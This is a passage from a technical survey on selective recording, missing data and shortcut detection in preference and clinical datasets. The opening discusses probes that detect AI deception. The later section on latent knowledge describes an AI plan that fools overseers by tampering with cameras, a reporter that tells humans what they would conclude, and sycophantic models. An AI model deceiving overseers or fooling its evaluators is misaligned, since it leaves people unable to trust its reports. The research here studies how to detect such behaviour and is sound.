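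One comparison in the same study does hint at a trace of the writing process. Probes trained on one kind of machine-written conversation and tested on the other machine-written kinds had a typical AUROC of 0.80 for instruction-following. With real conversations, the figure was 0.59. The machine-written kinds may resemble one another in ways that real conversations don't, which would make a probe look more general than it is. But the sets of real conversations were smaller, which could explain some of the difference.

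Even the "natural" behaviour in these tests is partly staged. A language model wrote Luikham's scenarios for spontaneous deception, and the AI judge that labelled the replies agreed with a human rater on 82% to 85% of a sample. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, the natural side of the comparison has no reliable labels, so the size of the loss between staged and natural deception remains uncertain.

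## What the records cannot identify

In the running example, users gave 160 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down to an assistant's 1,000 answers, and the other 800 answers drew no reaction. Suppose every thumbs-up marks a good answer and every thumbs-down marks a bad one. Without further assumptions, the share of good answers could still be anywhere from 16%, if all the unrated answers were bad, to 96%, if they were all good.

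A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. The share of good answers isn't identifiable here, and a longer log wouldn't change that. The range of possible values is as wide as the unrated share, so a million answers with the same proportions would still give a range of 80 percentage points.

An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how differently users treat good and bad answers. Let δ be the odds that a user reacts to a bad answer, divided by the odds that a user reacts to a good one. By Bayes' rule,

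odds that an unrated answer is good = δ × odds that a rated answer is good.

The odds that a rated answer is good are 160 to 40, or 4. If δ is 2, the odds for an unrated answer are 8, so 89% of unrated answers and 87% of all answers are good.

| Largest difference allowed in the odds of reacting | Good among unrated answers | Good among all answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 1) | 80% | 80% |
| Twofold, in either direction | 67–89% | 69–87% |
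| Fourfold | 50–94% | 56–91% |
| Tenfold | 29–98% | 39–94% |
| No limit | 0–100% | 16–96% |

Statisticians call δ a sensitivity parameter. The log contains no information about it, so the analyst has to get a plausible value from another source. On Yahoo's radio service, 22.5% of loved songs and 1.4% of hated songs had a rating, which corresponds to a δ of about 1/20. With that value, only 29% of the assistant's answers would be good. But listeners rarely heard songs they hated, so a δ of 1/20 probably exaggerates how selectively people click.

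The calculation also shows how much an operator has to assume to support a claim. To say that most of the 1,000 answers were good, the operator must argue that the odds of a reaction are at most about five times as high for good answers as for bad ones. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) suggests using sensitivity analysis and reporting ranges for preference data when the usual assumptions fail.

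### Copies and other one-sided feedback

Thumb buttons record some dislikes, but many products log only positive actions, such as copying an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or had no use for the text. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy happens only if the user likes the answer and acts on it.

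Let p be the chance that a user likes a given answer and a the chance that a user acts. If the two are independent given the content, the chance of a copy is p × a. When n users see the answer and k of them copy it, the log-likelihood is

k log(p × a) + (n − k) log(1 − p × a).

Only the product p × a appears in this formula, so every pair of values with the same product fits equally well. For example, a 20% copy rate fits 20% liking with certain action, or 80% liking with a 25% chance of action. For 1,000 users, these two accounts are:

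| Group | 20% like it, everyone acts | 80% like it, a quarter act |
|---|---|---|
| Like it and act (copy) | 200 | 200 |
| Like it, don't act | 0 | 600 |
| Dislike it, would have acted | 800 | 50 |
| Dislike it, wouldn't have acted | 0 | 150 |

The log shows 200 copies and 800 blanks in both cases. A developer who treats the blanks as dislikes is right about all of them in one case and wrong about three quarters of them in the other.

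Comparisons between kinds of answer are uncertain too. If users copy 20% of factual answers and 5% of conversational ones, they may like factual answers four times as often. Or they may like both equally often, but copy the factual answers they like four times as often because they have more use for the text. If the developer knows that a is the same for both kinds of answer, the log gives the ratio of the two approval rates. To find the rates themselves, the developer needs one more fact, such as the true approval rate for one kind of answer.

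### Two explanations with the same fit

Comparing how well statistical models with and without selective recording fit the data cannot, in general, show whether recording was selective. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any fitted model in which values are missing not at random, there is a model in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data exactly as well.

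With a single label, the proof takes four steps:

1. Fit any model in which the label is missing not at random.
2. Rewrite it in pattern-mixture form, as P(R | X), P(Y* | X, R = 1) for recorded cases, and P(Y* | X, R = 0) for unrecorded ones.
3. Replace P(Y* | X, R = 0) with P(Y* | X, R = 1), so that unrecorded cases look like recorded cases with the same content. The labels are now missing at random.
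4. Compare the likelihoods. An unrecorded case contributes P(R = 0 | X) times the sum of P(Y* | X, R = 0) over all values of Y*. That sum is 1 both before and after the replacement, so the fit hasn't changed.

In the running example, very different explanations fit the records equally well. The explanation in each row of this table predicts exactly 160 thumbs-up, 40 thumbs-down and 800 silent cases.

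| Explanation | Chance of reacting to a good answer | Chance of reacting to a bad answer | Good among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyed users react more | 18% | 33% | 88% |
| Reactions don't depend on quality | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Grateful users react more | 33% | 8% | 48% |

*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that at most one missing-at-random explanation fits any given distribution of observed data, provided that every kind of case has some chance of a complete record. With enough data, all methods that assume only missingness at random therefore converge on the same answer, even if it is wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption holds.

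Analysts sometimes report tests of one class against the other, but these tests depend on the assumed shape of the data. Suppose an analyst believes that quality scores follow a bell curve, finds few low scores in the records, and concludes that low scores tend to go unrecorded. A population with few low scores would produce the same records if the gaps were purely random. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) points out that such assumptions can separate the two classes, but that the data can't show whether the assumptions are true.

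#### A poll before a vote

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey taken about a month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia. The rules counted people who stayed home as voting no, so the relevant figure was the share who would both attend and vote yes. About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents answered "don't know" to the question about attendance, the question about independence, or both.

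Counting the uncertain answers against independence gives about 69%, and counting them in favour gives about 90%. The vote result was 88.5%. An analysis of only the people who had answered every question gave 92.8%, which is above the upper limit because it left out people who had answered "no" to one question and left the other open.

Nine models with different assumptions about the "don't know" answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of them had enough parameters to fit the observed answers perfectly, yet they filled in the missing ones very differently. When Molenberghs and colleagues converted these four into their missing-at-random counterparts, all four gave 89.2%, very close to the actual result.

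They take this as support for assuming missingness at random in the main analysis. But this is only one poll, and they could tell which estimate was best only because the vote took place. For the radio listeners, the equivalent check was a set of ratings of random songs, and the same assumption did badly on it.

### What remains testable

Despite the theorem, some models can be ruled out using the records. Two yes/no questions with gaps produce nine kinds of record: four with both answers, two with only the first, two with only the second, and one with neither. The nine frequencies must add up to 1, so eight of them are free to vary. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes models with only seven parameters, including some in which values are missing not at random. These models can't reproduce every possible set of frequencies, so a set that doesn't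 fit would count against them.

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) also gives a test for a strict form of missingness at random, in which recording depends only on variables that are never missing. The test requires at least two variables with gaps. Suppose graders A and B each skip some answers, and the topic of every answer is known. Under the strict assumption, A's marks on a given topic should be equally favourable whether or not B marked the same answers. If A calls 80% of answers on that topic good where B also graded and 60% where B skipped, the assumption is false.

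This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Rubin's original condition is weaker. It allows whether B skips to depend on A's mark when that mark is recorded. Mathur and colleagues show that a causal process can meet Rubin's condition without meeting the strict one only through special mechanisms, such as people leaving a study for good. Grading that stops at the first wrong step is another example. An analyst who knows of no such mechanism can reasonably treat a failed test as evidence of selective recording.

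A passed test is much weaker evidence, because A might skip exactly the answers that A would have marked as bad, and this comparison would not reveal it. Mohan and Pearl prove that no test exists when only one variable is incomplete, as with the thumbs in the running example.

### What restores identification

The most direct remedy is an audit sample. Suppose the operator draws 100 of the 800 unrated answers at random, has them graded, and finds that 70 are good. The estimate for all 1,000 answers is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 70% = 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 79%. These 100 labels narrow the range far more than any number of extra volunteered clicks could. But if 20 of the 100 can't be graded, the possible range widens by 16 points.

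Another option is to use a variable that affects recording but not the outcome. For example, the operator could ask a random half of users for a rating. In an invented example, 20% of the users who aren't asked give a rating anyway, and 80% of those ratings are positive. Of the users who are asked, 60% give a rating, and 75% of those are positive. The true share of good answers is the same in both halves because users were assigned at random. The ratings from users who weren't asked are consistent with a share between 16% and 96%, and those from users who were asked with a share between 45% and 85%, so the true share must lie between 45% and 85%.

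The operator needs a further assumption to get a single number. If δ is the same whether or not users are asked, only one share, about 69%, fits both halves. The assumption could fail if the request annoys people and changes their ratings.

A variable that is related to the outcome but doesn't directly affect recording can help even when people decide whether to respond based on the value they would report. In Mohan and Pearl's example, some people conceal their income because of how much they earn. Work experience affects income, is known for everyone, and influences disclosure only through income. Among people with the same income, those who disclose it therefore have the same range of experience as those who don't.

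The same method would work for the assistant if the operator ran an automatic check on every answer without showing users the result. Suppose 90% of the rated good answers pass the check, 30% of the rated bad answers pass, and 66% of all answers pass. If the share of good answers is s, then

0.66 = 0.90 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s),

so s is 60%. The method requires good and bad answers to pass at different rates. If the rates were 62% and 58%, an error of one point in the overall pass rate would change the estimate by 25 points.

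#### Causal graphs

These remedies all depend on knowing what affects recording. Mohan and Pearl represent such knowledge as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and an extra point for whether each variable gets recorded. In their example, some pupils in a school survey don't report their weight. If older pupils refuse more often, an arrow runs from age to recording, and the analyst can correct for age. If obese pupils refuse out of embarrassment, the arrow runs from obesity to its own recording, and no method can recover the true distribution from the survey alone, however large the sample. A thumb button has the same problem if users click it because an answer was bad.

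Some data that are missing not at random are still recoverable. Suppose a company collects ratings A from users and B from experts. Users are more likely to leave a rating when an answer contains the kind of error an expert would catch, and staff are more likely to request an expert's rating when the user seems unhappy. Each rating's recording depends on the other rating, which may itself be missing. If neither rating affects its own recording, and recording one doesn't affect recording the other, then

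P(A, B) = P(A, B, both recorded) / [P(A recorded | B, B recorded) × P(B recorded | A, A recorded)].

Every term on the right comes from observed cases. The formula gives more weight to the kinds of case that seldom receive both ratings.

An analyst can't determine the graph from the data alone. Mohan and Pearl present two graphs that are indistinguishable in the records but require different formulas for the same quantity. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) therefore treats missing data as a causal problem, in which the analyst asks what a record would contain if someone intervened to ensure the value was recorded.

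The graph also shows why adding more columns to X doesn't always help. Suppose talkative users react more often and difficult tasks get worse answers. Talkativeness and difficulty are independent overall, and both lengthen the conversation, but length affects neither reactions nor quality. Among conversations of the same length, a less talkative user is more likely to have had a difficult task. Correcting for length therefore creates a link between reactions and quality that wasn't there before.

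Mathur and colleagues recommend using fully recorded variables that affect the quantities of interest or their recording, and leaving out variables that are only associated with them. In a Swedish cohort study of changes in sexual identity, their analysis indicated that income should be left out, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

### Preference data as a causal problem

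Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this kind of reasoning to pairwise comparisons. They assume that each person has a potential choice for every prompt x and every pair of answers a and b, although the data contain only the choices for pairs that the person actually saw. Three assumptions connect the observed choices to the potential ones:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and pair.
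- **Unconfoundedness:** which prompt and pair a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions, the share of people who chose a over b when shown the pair equals the share of the whole population who would choose it. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the difference in reward:

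r(x, a) − r(x, b) = σ⁻¹(share who choose a).

The comparisons identify only this difference, so the overall level of the scores can vary freely from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a piece of code therefore doesn't show that the poem is the better answer. A developer who keeps every answer above a fixed score is relying on a level that the comparisons don't determine.

Positivity can't hold literally for text, since most prompts occur only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that choices depend on the text only through a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length. They then only need every combination of features to be possible, a condition they call latent positivity. This condition can still fail in practice. Complete answers are seldom short, for example, so a dataset may contain few examples that show how much people value completeness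 and brevity separately.

An experiment tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. The preferences came from a known reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and the correlation between the two qualities in the training pairs was varied. With no correlation, the reward model was right on 69.3% of similar test pairs and 64.5% of pairs in which the two qualities conflicted. With a correlation of 0.9, its accuracy fell to 67.6% on similar pairs and 57.8% on conflicting pairs.

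The conflicting pairs were harder even without any correlation, so the correlation accounts for about 5 of the 10 points in the final gap. This loss occurs because only pairs in which the qualities conflict reveal their relative weights. In the researchers' simplified model, such pairs fall from half of the data at zero correlation to about 14% at a correlation of 0.9. In principle, enough data would solve this, because every combination still occurs.

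#### Users who write the prompts they judge

Unconfoundedness fails when people judge answers to their own prompts, because their aims influence both what they ask and which answer they prefer. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break this link. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the problem with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. The two groups also wrote very different prompts. An augmented version adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as a helpfulness judgment on a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour.

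The researchers varied how often the prompt type matched the rater's aim in the training examples. They compared an ordinary reward model, which received the aim as an input, with one that also had to remove clues to the aim from its internal summary of the text. The table shows accuracy on mismatched test examples.

| Training examples where prompt and aim match | Ordinary model | Model that removes clues to the aim |
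|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

When prompt and aim always matched in training, both models did little better than chance on mismatched examples, and the more elaborate design didn't help. On matched examples they scored 64.1% and 68.4%, so an ordinary test set would have favoured the more elaborate model without revealing the problem. Making 10% of the training examples mismatched raised that model's accuracy on mismatched examples by more than 5 points, which suggests that a modest number of deliberately unusual comparisons can help more than a better architecture.

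In these experiments, the models were given each rater's aim. A company that collects votes from the public usually doesn't know the voters' aims, so it can't make the same correction. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for reasons or inferring their aims from other information. They also note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough when the data comes from several settings.

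### Can a method separate real quality from spurious features?

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in two situations, a model can learn a representation that contains all the information in the non-spurious factors behind a text and nothing else. Both situations require information that ordinary preference data lack.

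In one case, the developer knows and has measured a spurious feature, such as length. The method looks for everything in the text that is statistically independent of this feature. Changes in the feature must noticeably alter the distribution of every factor that depends on it, and two values of the feature, such as short and long, can be enough. But if accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy isn't independent of length, and the method will treat it as spurious too.

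In the other situation, nobody has identified the spurious feature, but the data show which rater made each judgment. Each rater's reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of some of the underlying factors, with weights that vary enough between raters. The two most important assumptions are that every rater uses all the genuine factors and that no spurious factor influences every rater. For example, if one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery, they share only accuracy and clarity.

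Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor used by every rater can't be distinguished from a real one. If every rater liked long answers, for example, length would count as genuine. This is a serious limitation, because people do share some of these tastes, such as a liking for lists. Conversely, accuracy could be mistaken for a spurious factor if some raters can't check the facts and so don't use it.

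Their experiments cover only cases where the spurious feature is known. In one, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to training answers so that it usually accompanied correct ones, then changed how often it did so in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In another, which linked product features to positive or negative reviews, the figures were 60% and 31%. Knowing which feature to remove helps, but the experiments don't test whether diverse raters can reveal an unknown one.

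### Reporting what is true or what the labeller would record

Even when every case has a label, the recorded label Y can differ from the truth Y*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which this difference is dangerous. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. The predicted video could look perfect even for a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the cameras.

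To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere internally. The researchers therefore want to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters could result:

- **The direct translator** converts the system's own information about the vault into an answer, so it gives Y*.
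- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the planned actions, so it gives Y.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever the labels are right, so they have the same training loss there. Their answers differ when a plan fools the people watching, which is when the answer matters most. Labelling mistakes make this worse because training then favours the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator's answers still match every label, while the direct translator's answers conflict with 10.

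An audit sample doesn't solve this problem if the same people, watching the same video, label the audited cases, because it then recovers the distribution of Y, not of Y*. Frauen and colleagues make a similar point about the case where an AI judge favours long answers and there are no unbiased human labels to compare with its judgments.

Another proposal for favouring the direct translator is to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the system's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers vary with the internal state but don't report what the state represents.

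A more recent approach is to tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the reward for wrongly agreeing with the user was larger when the evaluator was easier to sway. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator that couldn't be swayed at all, which was outside the training range. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. In three of the nine runs, however, it failed to learn the distinction and remained sycophantic.

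This task was easier than the vault problem in one important way. The training data included direct evidence that truthful answers sometimes scored higher, because the stricter evaluators already scored rejecting a wrong answer above accepting it. In a second experiment, all the training articles were politically slanted and labeled with their slant. When asked for an "unbiased" article, the trained model produced even-handed results 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model, before any training on the slanted articles, reached 82.0%. It therefore already had a usable concept of "unbiased", but nobody can yet check whether a model's concept of a perfect evaluator covers tampering that no human could detect.

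## Detecting reliance on the recording process

It's often impossible to tell from records why people recorded some cases and not others. A trained model is easier to study, because an analyst can run it as often as needed on chosen inputs. The analyst wants to measure D, the change in the model's output when only the way a case was recorded changes. They can measure D directly by recording the same case in two ways and comparing the outputs. The other tests usually take less work, but their results are more likely to have other explanations.

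### Predicting from the record alone

The easiest test is to remove the content from every case and train a new model on what is left, such as times, counts, lengths and indicators of missing values. If this model predicts the label well, the data contain a shortcut.

The idea comes from research on natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A system should need the premise to do this. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, the largest of the ten datasets tested, the network chose the right label 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. It beat that rule on six of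 the ten datasets.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the clues to how people wrote the sentences. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. They often added a negation to write a contradiction, and a purpose or cause to write a neutral hypothesis. As a result, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer were entailments. Hypotheses written by language models contain clues too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model worked much better on those from other language models than on the human-written ones in SNLI.

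Intensive-care records give a similar result. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, a model given only measurement frequencies and missing-data rates predicted 12-hour mortality with an AUROC of 0.76. A model given the measured values scored 0.85, and one given both scored 0.86.

As with the models trained on hospital bills, this doesn't show that the model with an AUROC of 0.85 relied on measurement frequency. Gururangan and colleagues did infer reliance from a strong baseline. They found that one of the best inference models was right on 93% of the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right, but on only 73% of the others. However, those other examples may have been harder.

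Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise by editing it and leaving the hypothesis unchanged. In one example, the hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. Changing her location in the premise from a green field to the Sahara changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

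A model given both sentences labeled about 73% of 300 edited SNLI pairs correctly, so it was clearly using the premise. But it had scored 91% on ordinary pairs, and it scored only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, so the shortcut may still have had some influence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that reliance on part of the input depends on both.

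A baseline's poor score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, where only the two words together reveal the label. A baseline given one sentence can do no better than chance, but a model given both can use the code words to get every label right. A baseline given only formatting would likewise miss a shortcut in which bold type marks the preferred answer in mathematics and the rejected one in programming.

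A strong baseline can reveal a problem with the labels. In several benchmarks, an AI judge must find the step at which an AI agent's failed run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that look only at a step's position, such as always choosing the last one. In τ-bench, a benchmark of agents in settings such as airline service, replaying the run could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. The remaining labels follow a convention, often marking the point where the agent gave up, and position predicts them well. When the study scored only failures with a verified step, the rules' accuracy fell to near chance.

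### Controls for the measurement pattern

The next test compares a full model with versions that keep the measurement pattern but omit the measured values. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pattern is enough for the task. If it does, the values contributed to the full model's accuracy, though the pattern may have too.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to a model trained on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The model uses 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 complications doctors will newly record in the following two years. The researchers limited the inputs to 39 routine tests, averaged repeats from the same day and filled every gap with an estimate. The inputs therefore didn't show which tests doctors had ordered,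 but they still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

A separate model given only the counts and the time span had a mean AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. The measurement pattern alone gives 64% of the full model's advantage over guessing. The researchers then shuffled the tests, so that a potassium value, for example, might appear in albumin's place. The AUROC fell to 0.57, although the number and spacing of measurement days hadn't changed.

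Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend on which tests gave which values, not on ordering habits. The shuffle rules out a model that uses only timing. But 0.57 is well below the 0.649 achievable from timing, so the shuffled values probably pushed the model toward wrong predictions as well as removing information. The shuffle therefore can't show how much of the original 0.734 came from timing.

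In the same study, the researchers also tested how much of the accuracy came from tests that doctors order because they already suspect the complication. When they excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the last measurement, the AUROC hardly changed for deaths and fell by 0.03 to 0.06 for the other groups of complications. Suspicion within those 90 days therefore explains only a small part of the accuracy, although doctors can suspect a complication for longer than that.

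In *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Liu and Zhang (2026) separated content from timing by retraining their models with different inputs. The models use a minute of pulse recording to predict whether a patient will report pain. They can also use an earlier recording from the preceding four hours, if there is one. The earlier pulse is content, but whether that recording exists and how old it is partly reflect how often staff assessed the patient. The researchers trained the models on intensive-care records and tested them both there and in an emergency department.

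The table gives average precision, which summarises across all possible thresholds the share of flagged cases that are correct. A model that gives everyone the same score has an average precision equal to the share of reports that mention pain.

| Inputs | Intensive care | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Current pulse, earlier pulse and timing | 0.855 | 0.824 |
| Current pulse and timing | 0.778 | 0.726 |
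| Current pulse | 0.709 | 0.721 |
| Timing | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| Same score for everyone | 0.610 | 0.635 |

In intensive care, adding the history raised average precision by 0.146, from 0.709 to 0.855. Timing accounts for 0.069 of the gain and the earlier pulse for 0.077. A reader comparing only the first and third rows would have attributed the whole gain to the patient's earlier pulse, although timing alone provided nearly half. Even the 0.077 isn't purely physiological, because removing the earlier pulse also removed the number and length of its usable segments.

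Retraining shows what a model can learn from a set of inputs, but the finished model may have learned something else. To find out, an analyst has to change that model's inputs.

### Thinning and masking

Thinning means deleting some of a case's records at random and running the model again. Suppose a patient had 12 glucose tests in a day. An analyst keeps three at random, repeats the draw many times and averages the predicted risks. If the model uses the average glucose level, its predictions will be noisier, but they should be too high about as often as too low. If they are consistently lower than the prediction from all 12 tests, the model may be treating frequent testing as a sign of illness.

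The predicted risk can also fall consistently if the model ignores the number of tests but uses the highest value, because thinning often removes that value. For normally distributed values, the highest of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of three only 0.8. The analyst can check for this by always keeping the highest value and thinning the rest.

Limiting how many measurement periods each patient contributes can also reveal that a result depends on a few heavily monitored people. Lübberstedt and colleagues set the limit at ten for most complications but 20 for myelodysplastic syndrome, a rare bone-marrow disorder. The AUROC for this disorder was 0.71 with the limit of 20 and 0.62 with the usual limit of ten. All 21 positive periods in the test data came from only four patients, one of whom supplied nine, so neither figure is reliable.

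For the other complications, average accuracy changed little when the researchers varied the limit from 5 to 20 periods or the length of a period from 7 to 90 days, so the result doesn't depend on one way of dividing the data. The model may still rely on testing frequency, because sicker patients can have more measurement days within every period.

Masking hides one input from a trained model and measures how much accuracy falls. When Lübberstedt and colleagues hid the two estimates of kidney filtration, the AUROC for kidney disease fell by 0.086, as a doctor would expect if the model relied on physiology. But masking can mislead when inputs overlap. Hiding age caused the largest loss for cardiovascular disease, yet retraining the model without age changed its overall accuracy by only 0.004, because other inputs could supply the same information. Conversely, if a model can infer testing frequency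 from either of two columns, hiding only one may not reduce accuracy. An analyst who suspects that a model uses a recording signal should therefore mask at once every column that carries it.

### Recording the same case twice

A matched re-recording keeps the content the same and changes only how it is recorded. For example, two nurses might write notes on the same patient, or one employee might describe an incident in 100 words and again in 300. If writers are randomly assigned to versions, the average difference in the model's output estimates D for that change. A clear difference is the most direct evidence that the model relies on the recording process.

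A difference near zero is evidence only about the change and the cases the analyst tested. A model that ignores a record's length may still respond to its author or the hour it was written. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out, as when length raises the scores of mild cases and lowers those of severe ones. The analyst should therefore look at the differences within groups as well as the average.

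With AI systems, editing an existing record takes less work than recording it again. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses such edits to test judges that look for the faulty step in an agent's run. It moves one cue within the run and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a judge that depends on the cue might stop finding the error without choosing the step where the cue now is.

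*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used such edits to test a language inference model. When a hypothesis was more than one and a half times as long as its premise, a language model rewrote the pair to remove this pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. The inference model's predicted probability of "neutral" fell by 11.1 percentage points on average. The training data contained the association between length and neutral labels that Gururangan and colleagues had described, and the drop shows that the model used it.

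This conclusion depends on the edits preserving the content. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label. The other six could account for up to 6 points of an average shift, if each had moved the model from complete confidence in the old label to none. The length effect is too large to explain this way, but some of the smaller effects, at just under 7 points, are close to that limit. Edits can also leave their own traces, which is why *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewrote both answers in each pair.

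### Other sites, periods and reviewers

An analyst can also test a model on data that was recorded differently, such as data from another hospital, data collected after a guideline changed, or labels from reviewers who supplied none of the training data. If the model relies on local recording habits, its accuracy should fall. But accuracy can fall for many other reasons, because the cases and the meaning of the labels usually change along with the recording policy.

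Lübberstedt and colleagues tested their German model on American hospital patients in the MIMIC database. The AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections and from 0.66 to 0.56 for bacterial infections. It fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 for kidney disease and stayed at 0.65 for type 2 diabetes. German and American hospitals follow different rules for coding infections, and the American patients were acutely ill. The researchers say they can't separate these possible causes with the data. Different coding of the labels could have caused the drop even if the model relied only on physiology.

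A timing-only model makes a more informative comparison when it is tested at both sites. In the study by Ding and colleagues, timing helped mainly in intensive care, where it added 0.069 to average precision, compared with 0.005 in the emergency department. The earlier pulse helped at both sites, adding 0.077 in intensive care and 0.098 in the emergency department.

Timing may even have made the model less accurate at the new site. The researchers took pairs of reports from the same patient, one with pain and one without, made within four hours of each other, and counted how often the model scored the report with pain higher. The model with the full history did so 72% of the time, the one with only the current pulse 59%, and the one with the current pulse and timing 53%, barely better than chance. The last two figures come from 145 patients and their confidence intervals overlap, so it's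 uncertain whether timing reduced accuracy, but it clearly couldn't replace the earlier pulse readings.

Steady accuracy at a second site doesn't rule out reliance on the recording process, because both sites may share a habit, such as testing sick patients more often. The same is true of steady accuracy across time periods. The cancer model's average AUROC was 0.72 before 2013, 0.66 from 2013 to 2018 and 0.75 after 2018, but the study didn't compare the hospital's ordering habits across those periods.

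The test data can also depend on the recording process. *Predicting 12- and 24-month documented CKD progression from routine laboratory data*, a study of chronic kidney disease, evaluated its models on data from a later period. It excluded 43% of eligible patients from the 12-month evaluation and 65% from the 24-month one, mostly because they hadn't had the later kidney tests needed to confirm the outcome. A model could look stable over time because the evaluation covers only patients who keep coming back for testing.

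### Automated searches and internal features

All the tests so far require an analyst to suspect a particular signal. UNMASK searches for candidates automatically. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program discards duplicates and faulty code, and keeps patterns whose association with a label in one part of the data also holds in another. It then edits the patterns out of examples and measures how the classifier's predictions change.

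On MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, 625 proposals were reduced to ten patterns. The edits confirmed that BERT, a language model, used nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, used six. Both models had learned from the same examples, so knowing which shortcuts a dataset contains isn't enough to predict which ones a model will use.

The pattern with the strongest association failed the test on both models. It combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis, and it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model won't necessarily use a pattern just because it has a strong association. But removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some patterns that passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions,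 so the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect.

In film reviews, the search found words such as "excellent" and "terrible" that predict whether a review is favourable. Only 13 of these patterns had enough examples to test, and none passed the test for a shortcut. The edits preserved the reviewer's opinion, and the model's answer stayed the same, as expected of a model that had learned to recognise opinions. A test based on association alone would have flagged these words as shortcuts.

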